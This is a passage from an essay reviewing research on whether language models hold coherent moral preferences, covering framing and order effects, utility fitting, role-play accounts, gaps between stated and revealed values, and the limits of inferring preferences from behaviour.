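*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) reported consistent moral preferences in 15 models from 2023 and 2024. The models rated nine statements from a questionnaire on utilitarianism, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Some statements supported harming a few people for a greater good, and others helping strangers even when it requires personal sacrifice. The models rated each statement under six versions of the instructions, some with the scale reversed, and the results are averages over all six.

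Most of the models rejected harm more strongly than people did. GPT-4, for example, averaged 2.04, compared with 3.31 for people. Most also showed stronger support for helping strangers, though GPT-4 matched people almost exactly and two other large models scored lower. The averages were similar on 90 new statements, so they probably did not depend on the original wording.

Marraffini and colleagues counted a result as consistent if its ratings varied less than a cut-off they chose by eye, which excluded 5 of 30 measurements. A model that answered "neither agree nor disagree" every time would have passed easily, while one with firm views that differed from statement to statement could have failed. The benchmark gives good evidence that models generally tend to reject harm, but it doesn't test whether a model ranks one value above another when they conflict.

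### Do larger models have more coherent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that coherent value systems emerge as language models grow. They tested 23 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes. These ranged from "You receive a kayak" to a 10% fall in global poverty, so many of the choices weren't moral ones. The models had to answer "A" or "B", usually ten times for each prompt, and the researchers averaged the results over both orders of each pair.

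They then gave each outcome x a utility, a number for how much the model favours it, which varies around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If x has an average utility one point higher than y and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. Choices that fitted this formula perfectly would also fit both weak and random utility.

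The formula predicted choices better in larger models, and in the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled groups of three had circular preferences. This conflicts less than it seems to with the results of Wasson and colleagues, who also found few circular preferences but counted a set as failing weak utility if it contained even one. If 1% of groups were circular, independently of one another, about 30% of sets with 35 groups would fail. The actual failure rate was 40%.

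Mazeika and colleagues also found that utilities in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed similar when they changed the language, punctuation, option labels or wording of the question. This is evidence that surface noise doesn't fully explain the models' choices. However, this similarity is easier to get when the outcomes are as different as a kayak and an asteroid impact than when they are two plausible answers to a dilemma. Better evidence comes from open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, where the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

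"Utility Engineering" interprets order effects as a way for models to express indifference. When GPT-4o was offered $3,000 or a car, it chose whichever option was labelled "A" in both orders. When the sum rose to $10,000 it always took the money, and when it fell to $1,000 it always took the car. In many models, averaging over both orders also made the formula fitted to the model's choices better at predicting new ones. The example is convincing, but a default answer that matters only in close cases would produce the same choices without the model signalling anything.

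### A ranking of countries that disappeared

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) raise the most widely applicable objection in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They tested five models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the answer scale, or asking for a number instead of the text of an answer, often shifted responses by more than the typical difference between countries.

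Khan and colleagues also retested the claim in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. When GPT-4o compared lives from 11 countries on a four-point scale that forced it to favour one side, it again ranked some countries above others. When they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose "No preference" in 100% of comparisons.

They conclude that the ranking was largely a product of the forced choice. That is partly right, but forcing a choice can't by itself explain which countries ranked higher. If GPT-4o had been indifferent and chosen by position, comparing each pair in both orders would have given every country the same score. The model seems to have leaned consistently toward some countries, but too weakly to show when it could decline to choose. Training may also have taught it to call all lives equal, regardless of how it would choose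 in a less obvious test.

A weak preference for one country can still produce a large exchange rate between lives, because the rate depends as much on how little the model responds to extra lives as on how strongly it favours a country. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utility to the number of lives N with the curve a ln(N) + b. If two countries have the same a, their exchange rate is e^(d/a), where d is the difference in b. If a is 0.2 and d is 0.46, the exchange rate is ten to one. But if each utility has a variance of 1, the model would choose the favoured country only 63% of the time when the numbers of lives were equal.

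Khan and colleagues accept that preferences may be stable in narrower settings, and they don't claim that such evaluations are always invalid. They tested the country ranking only on GPT-4o and averaged ratings instead of fitting utilities, so their result doesn't refute the broader finding that larger models have fewer circular preferences.

### When averaging finds a view and when it creates one

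Averaging can recover a model's preference when the effect being averaged out is equally strong in opposite directions. In Huang's formula for answering habits, a model that leans toward an action (a positive θ) chooses it more than half the time on average across both orders, however large the effect of the action's position (m).

The average may still make the preference look much weaker than it would without the position effect. A decisive model (s = 0.1) with θ = 0.1 and m = 0.5 chooses the action 99.8% of the time in one order and 1.8% in the other, for an average of 50.8%. This is on the correct side of 50%, but ten samples in each order could easily fail to show it.

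When a model ranks values differently in different contexts, averaging its choices can produce a ranking that it shows in none of them. For example, a model might rank honesty first, fairness second and loyalty third in stories about work, and reverse that order in stories about families. Suppose that in both settings fairness wins 40% of its comparisons with the top value and 90% of those with the bottom value. Averaged over the two settings, fairness wins 65% of its comparisons with each of the other values and ranks first, although it ranked second in both settings. The average would hide a sensible distinction between work and family.

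One way to tell these cases apart is to check whether the average ranking predicts the individual answers. At the fourth severity level, GPT-5.2's average ranking agrees with its majority choice on all 21 pairs in both orders, while Grok's agrees on only 4 of the 21 when the order is reversed.

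## Whether such a model has a moral view, and what it learned from people

Someone who holds a view about a dilemma should give the same verdict whenever the morally important facts are the same. Language models often don't, and neither do people. When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave the same people six dilemmas twice, a week apart, 54% reversed at least one verdict. We don't conclude that these people have no moral views, so inconsistency alone isn't enough to conclude, as some people do, that language models have none.

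One could defend the argument by saying that models also shift with features that don't affect people's judgments, and there is some evidence for this. In Cheung and colleagues' second study, the models mostly leaned toward "no" even when the question was reversed, while people did not. In Vitali and Banaji's experiment, the effect of order depended heavily on a stranger's profession in two models but hardly at all in people.

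Many other features have no human comparison. Oh and Demberg found that Llama 3.1 70B changed its choice in 37% of self-driving-car dilemmas when they swapped the option labels, but they didn't give the relabelled dilemmas to people. The argument also can't apply equally to every model, because the models differ a great deal. Claude Opus 5, for example, had only small answering biases in Huang's tests.

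A model can also have a moral view alongside an answering habit. A model that tends to answer "no" may still favor one action, and an experimenter can detect this by also asking the reversed question and averaging the results. If no preference remains after the habit cancels out, that is better evidence that the model has no view. Llama 3.1 70B's choices between men and women came close to this. GPT-4o showed a clearer preference in the footbridge case, where it rejected pushing someone off under all four of Himmelreich's prompts.

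### Good answers and good reasons

A model can give consistent moral judgments for bad reasons. In a 2026 *Nature* article, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and others distinguish moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if it gives morally appropriate answers, and it is competent if it gives them for the reasons that make them appropriate.

Suppose two models both advise against lying to a spouse. One responds to the harm that deception does, and the other has learned that the words "lie" and "wrong" tend to occur together. They perform equally well until the lie is part of planning a surprise party. Joshua May, a philosopher who co-wrote the article, gave the surprise party example to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham. He added that it makes no moral difference whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. A competent model should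 take the party into account but not the day of the week.

Asking a model for its reasons doesn't show whether it has a moral view, because it may have learned the reasons from the same text as the verdicts. A model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. Favourable ratings of a model's advice can't rule this out, because they are evidence only of its performance. For example, *Scientific American* describes a study by Dillion and colleagues in which 900 people rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral and trustworthy than advice by Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for the *New York Times*.

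May and his co-authors want tests that use unfamiliar cases and vary both relevant and irrelevant details. One of their cases, which few textbooks are likely to discuss, involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on six models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In their first experiment, models and people answered questions about 12 published scenarios, and 590 other people compared the answers in pairs. None of the models did significantly worse than people on any of five measures, such as identifying the morally relevant features. The second experiment used 12 new scenarios that mixed relevant features with irrelevant details, and several models did significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant features.

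The results suggest that standard dilemmas make the task easier by leaving out all irrelevant details. But the differences in the first experiment were modest. GPT-4o's largest reported lead over people corresponds to winning about 58% of the comparisons, and the human answer for each scenario was the best of four to six. The judges also saw only written answers, so even this test measured only how well the models appeared to reason.

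Kilov and colleagues compare predicting moral verdicts to predicting how people answer arithmetic questions. A perfect predictor would repeat common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, and nobody would call it good at arithmetic. If framing effects are mistakes, a model that perfectly learned people's sensitivity to framing would likewise repeat their mistakes, and nobody should call it good at moral judgment on that basis.

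The comparison is less convincing where moral questions have no agreed answers. Three of the same researchers, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), accept this in *Beyond Verdicts*, a later survey of 69 papers. They argue that reasonable people disagree too much for evaluators to treat one set of verdicts as the truth, and they recommend judging whether a model's answers are reasonable and consistent. Consistency alone won't be enough, since De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues made a model more consistent without making it judge better.

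Competence is also different from having a view. A bigot may have firm moral views based on irrelevant features, and a thoughtful person may see every relevant consideration and remain undecided. A model that fails a competence test could therefore still have stable priorities, though perhaps bad ones.

### Verdicts that belong to a character

A verdict may instead belong to a character the model is playing. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a chatbot continues a conversation as a certain kind of speaker would. The prompt helps determine who that speaker is. Their account is mainly about base models, which have learned from text in the voices of a huge variety of people and fictional characters.

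On this account, many characters could fit what a model has said so far in a moral conversation, and each new answer rules some of them out. The model doesn't choose one character at the start and stick to it. Shanahan and colleagues compare it to a chatbot playing 20 questions. A human player thinks of an object and answers questions about it, but the chatbot gives answers that fit its earlier ones without having settled on an object. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits all the same answers.

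This would explain why a model can sound principled in every conversation and still contradict itself across conversations. Suppose that 70% of the characters who fit a prompt would pull the lever in the trolley case and open a floodgate in a similar case, and the other 30% would do neither. In separate conversations, the two verdicts would match only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). In a single conversation they should always match, because the first answer rules out the characters who would have answered differently.

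An experimenter would need to word the second case so that a consistent character has to change its answer from "yes" to "no". Otherwise, a model that repeated its first answer would pass.

Existing results are mixed. The models Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested blamed the narrator far less often when they were not instructed to judge the story, which fits a change of role from judge to sympathetic friend. Park and colleagues' results with a GPT-3.5 model fit less well with the idea that a model's judgments depend on its role. The model condemned the footbridge push whatever age, religion and education they assigned it, and its moral attitudes stayed closer to those of conservatives even when it had called itself liberal.

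Post-training could explain this by making one character, the helpful assistant, much more likely than the others. The role-play account can explain almost any result, since one can always say that a new wording brought out a new character. It is testable only when it predicts a result in advance, as in the floodgate example.

Shanahan and colleagues say that the underlying base model has no "true authentic voice" and no beliefs of its own. That may be right, but the assistant's verdicts could still be stable. Users can rely on its moral priorities, whether they belong to the model or to the character, if the same character appears under nearly every prompt and gives the same priorities each time. They can't rely on them if ordinary changes of wording bring out different characters.

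### Whether stated values predict choices

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which they show in their choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) predicts that models will have a gap between the two because they learned from people, who have the same gap.

The gap may be larger in models. MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a 2024 study by Nunes and colleagues that compared abstract values with judgments of concrete acts. The values explained 1% to 10% of the variation in GPT-4's and Claude 2.1's judgments and 17% to 38% in people's, so most of the variation had other causes even in people. A low figure doesn't necessarily indicate hypocrisy, because values can't explain much variation if the answers hardly vary.

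Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Gap* that the size of the gap between a model's stated values and its choices depends heavily on which answers the model may give. They tested 24 models on 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and justice. For each model, they made one ranking by asking which of two values mattered more and another from its choices in 3,000 dilemmas, then correlated the two.

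When the models had to pick a side in both the abstract comparisons and the dilemmas, the correlation varied widely and was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B. Mahajan and colleagues then let the models answer "depends" or "equal preference" in the abstract comparisons and ignored those answers when they built the stated ranking. Llama's correlation rose to about 0.7, though its choices in the dilemmas had not changed. When the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

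The rise to 0.7 is good evidence that some stated values predict choices. But this result excludes the comparisons that a model declined to decide, which made up at least 48% of the total for every model. The fall to zero is weak evidence of hypocrisy, because many models had so few definite choices left that the second ranking was unreliable.

"Depends" can also be the most accurate statement of a person's values. Someone who puts honesty above privacy in court but below it at a doctor's office has no general ranking of the two. If they have to state one, some of their choices will contradict it, even if every choice is sensible.

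An experiment by Mahajan and colleagues raises more doubt about whether the stated rankings guide choices. They put each model's own ranking in its system prompt before it judged the dilemmas. This rarely made its choices fit the ranking better and often made them fit worse, including in the Claude models. If the ranking had already guided the choices, repeating it should have done little harm. The choices were answers to written dilemmas, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would do if it could act.

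### Whether context-sensitivity is a mistake

So far the argument has treated most framing effects as failures. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 2008 that they are failures in people too, and make moral intuitions unreliable. He reasoned that wording and order don't affect whether an act is wrong, so if they often change people's verdicts, many of those verdicts must be false. He concluded that people shouldn't trust a moral intuition without independent support.

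Demaree-Cotton replies that the published effects are too small to support this conclusion. Most people would give the same verdict under either wording, so intuitions could be imperfect but still reliable enough to use. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong later showed each participant both versions and concluded that the results strengthen the case against some moral judgments.

If a question has one right answer regardless of wording, then whenever a verdict changes between two wordings, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong. So if a share f of verdicts changes, average accuracy across the two wordings can be at most 1 − f/2. Demaree-Cotton's estimate of 22% for the story about selling a car gives a maximum of 89%. Llama 3.1 70B's 37% for swapped labels gives about 82%, and the 7.5% for small edits to Reddit stories gives 96%. The limit holds even if the changes are random, because verdicts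 that are wrong by chance still lower accuracy.

These maximums are compatible with Demaree-Cotton's reply, but they can't show that intuitions are reliable, because a person or model could give the same false verdict every time. The averages also hide how much verdicts change in hard cases, where they change most.

Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that even if framing rarely changes which side people take, it can change how strongly they feel. This is a problem because philosophers rely on that strength when they weigh one intuition against another. In a model, the closest equivalent to strength of feeling is the choice probability. If a new wording lowers approval from 95% to 60%, the majority verdict stays the same, but users get the opposite advice 40% of the time instead of 5%.

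Sometimes there may be no earlier judgment for the wording to distort. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often construct a preference when asked for it. In his experiments with Sarah Lichtenstein, people chose a bet with a high chance of a small win over one with a low chance of a large win, yet set a higher price on the second bet. People focus more on the chance of winning when they choose and more on the amount when they set a price, so neither answer is a better guide to what they really preferred. Landy and colleagues found similar reversals when people judged which of two actions was more moral.

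If moral verdicts work this way, a model that forms its verdict while answering, without a stored answer, would not differ from people in that respect. But some ways of forming a verdict are still better than others. We would object if a judge's sentence depended on the colour of the case file, even if the judge had no sentence in mind before the hearing.

In *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue that removing biases from models is not a neutral improvement, because a bias can be an error in one setting and a useful adaptation in another. For example, a doctor who describes a treatment by its survival rate may be giving the patient hope. They also argue that correcting a bias means deciding what the answer should have been. If a self-driving car favours inaction and stays on course toward three pedestrians,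 making it swerve into one is also a moral choice.

The argument is persuasive for omission bias, because many people sincerely believe that killing is worse than letting die. Dentella and colleagues extend it to the yes–no bias, where it is only half right. A model that answers "no" both to leaving a meeting and to staying in it endorses two incompatible acts, which no moral outlook recommends. But they are right that someone still has to decide which answer to change, because making the model consistent doesn't settle whether it should tell the user to leave or stay.

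### Three readings of the same human verdicts

A model that learns from people inherits this problem, because their mistaken verdicts aren't labeled as mistakes. In the invented example from the beginning, 70% of people approve of an act under one wording and 40% under another. Suppose the first wording describes pulling the lever as saving five people and the second as killing one. There are at least three ways to interpret the figures.

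People might have a fixed value that the wording biases, but the figures don't show the unbiased level of support. It would be 55% if the two wordings biased answers equally in opposite directions, 70% if only the "killing" wording biased them, and 40% if only the "saving" wording did.

People might instead have a fixed value and make random errors. If true support were 55% and each wording got ten answers, a gap of 30 points or more would appear about a quarter of the time. With hundreds of answers, it would almost never appear. The gap also can't be explained by one wording being more confusing, because random errors pull a result toward 50% but not past it, and these two results are on opposite sides of 50%.

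Or people's values might depend on context. One wording reminds them of the duty to rescue and the other of the duty not to kill, and they sincerely stand by both answers.

The table shows what each reading predicts for two new wordings. The first mentions both the five and the one. The second describes the killing in language twice as forceful.

| Reading | Both outcomes mentioned | "Killing" wording, twice the push |
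|---|---|---|
| Fixed value plus bias (equal pushes) | 55% | 25% |
| Fixed value plus random error | 55% | 55% |
| Value that depends on context | Depends on which duty readers find more important | About 40%, unless the wording raises a new consideration |

A model trained to predict text does best by giving 70% and 40% for the two original wordings, whichever reading is true. It has to generalise to the new wordings, and may do so in a way that fits none of the readings. Models' shifts on individual dilemmas match people's only weakly, which suggests that this often happens.

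The readings also differ on what a good adviser should have learned. If the wording biases people, the adviser should give the same advice under both wordings, but if people's values depend on context, removing the difference in advice would leave out part of what they value.

### Why behaviour alone can't separate values from errors

No amount of data can settle which reading is right without further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, a study of machines that try to infer what people want from what they do.

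They describe a person as a reward function R, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π, where π is the person's behaviour in every possible situation.

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward. Someone who accepts pulling the lever when it "saves five" and rejects it when it "kills one" could therefore be described as having any reward function, given a suitable planner.

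| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| To save the most lives | Well, except when the word "kill" interferes |
| Never to kill | Well, except when the word "save" interferes |
| To accept under one wording and reject under the other | Perfectly |
| Nothing at all | By a fixed rule that ignores wants |
| To reject under the first wording and accept under the second | As badly as possible |

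The usual remedy is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every description that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program that produces the behaviour. The descriptions in the last three rows need almost nothing beyond that program, so they are among the simplest. Simplicity also can't distinguish a value from its opposite, because reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds very little to the program.

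The first two rows probably need a longer program, because it has to specify when each word interferes and by how much. This part of the result is a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples. In one, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic account of human bias would have to include many such details. The proof about the simplest descriptions assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any description short.

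More observations wouldn't help, because the result holds even when the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. The three readings of the 70 and 40 led to different predictions only because they included extra assumptions, for example, that a bias grows steadily with the strength of the wording.

People do work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational, which they call normative assumptions. For instance, almost everyone would accept that relabelling an option from "Case 1" to "(A)" can't change which lives to save. Given that assumption, a shift caused by the labels is an error in a person or a model. There is no similar agreement about whether wording a choice as "save" or "kill" should affect the judgment, and still less about whether harming a friend is worse than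 harming a stranger.

Asking people which of their own verdicts were mistakes would provide useful data, but framing can affect those answers too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions changes how people assess their own values. They also cite an experiment in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2012 study, the order of cases affected which general principles philosophers endorsed. Treating people's considered judgments as the correct ones is an assumption, though a reasonable one.

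We can also learn from the process that produces the behaviour. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and think that her hand is better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe from his confident manner that his hand is better. She calls in both cases, but if we could read the procedure she follows, we could see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose.

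This approach is more promising for models than for people, because researchers can read a model's activations much more easily than a person's thoughts. They still have to know what the activations mean, and Armstrong and Mindermann note the same difficulty with the labels in Alice's procedure. For example, Sauter and Schirmer's direction in Llama 3.1 8B may reflect more than sensitivity to context.

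Post-training also requires assumptions, because ratings are human behaviour too. When a rater prefers a cautious answer to a question about "killing one", the developer has to decide whether the rating reflects a value or the effect of the word "killing". The developer could collect better evidence by showing raters two wordings of the same question, with the model's answer to each, and asking whether the difference between the answers is justified. The developer would still be assuming that the raters' comparison is more trustworthy than their separate reactions, but could state that assumption and test how much the result depends on it.
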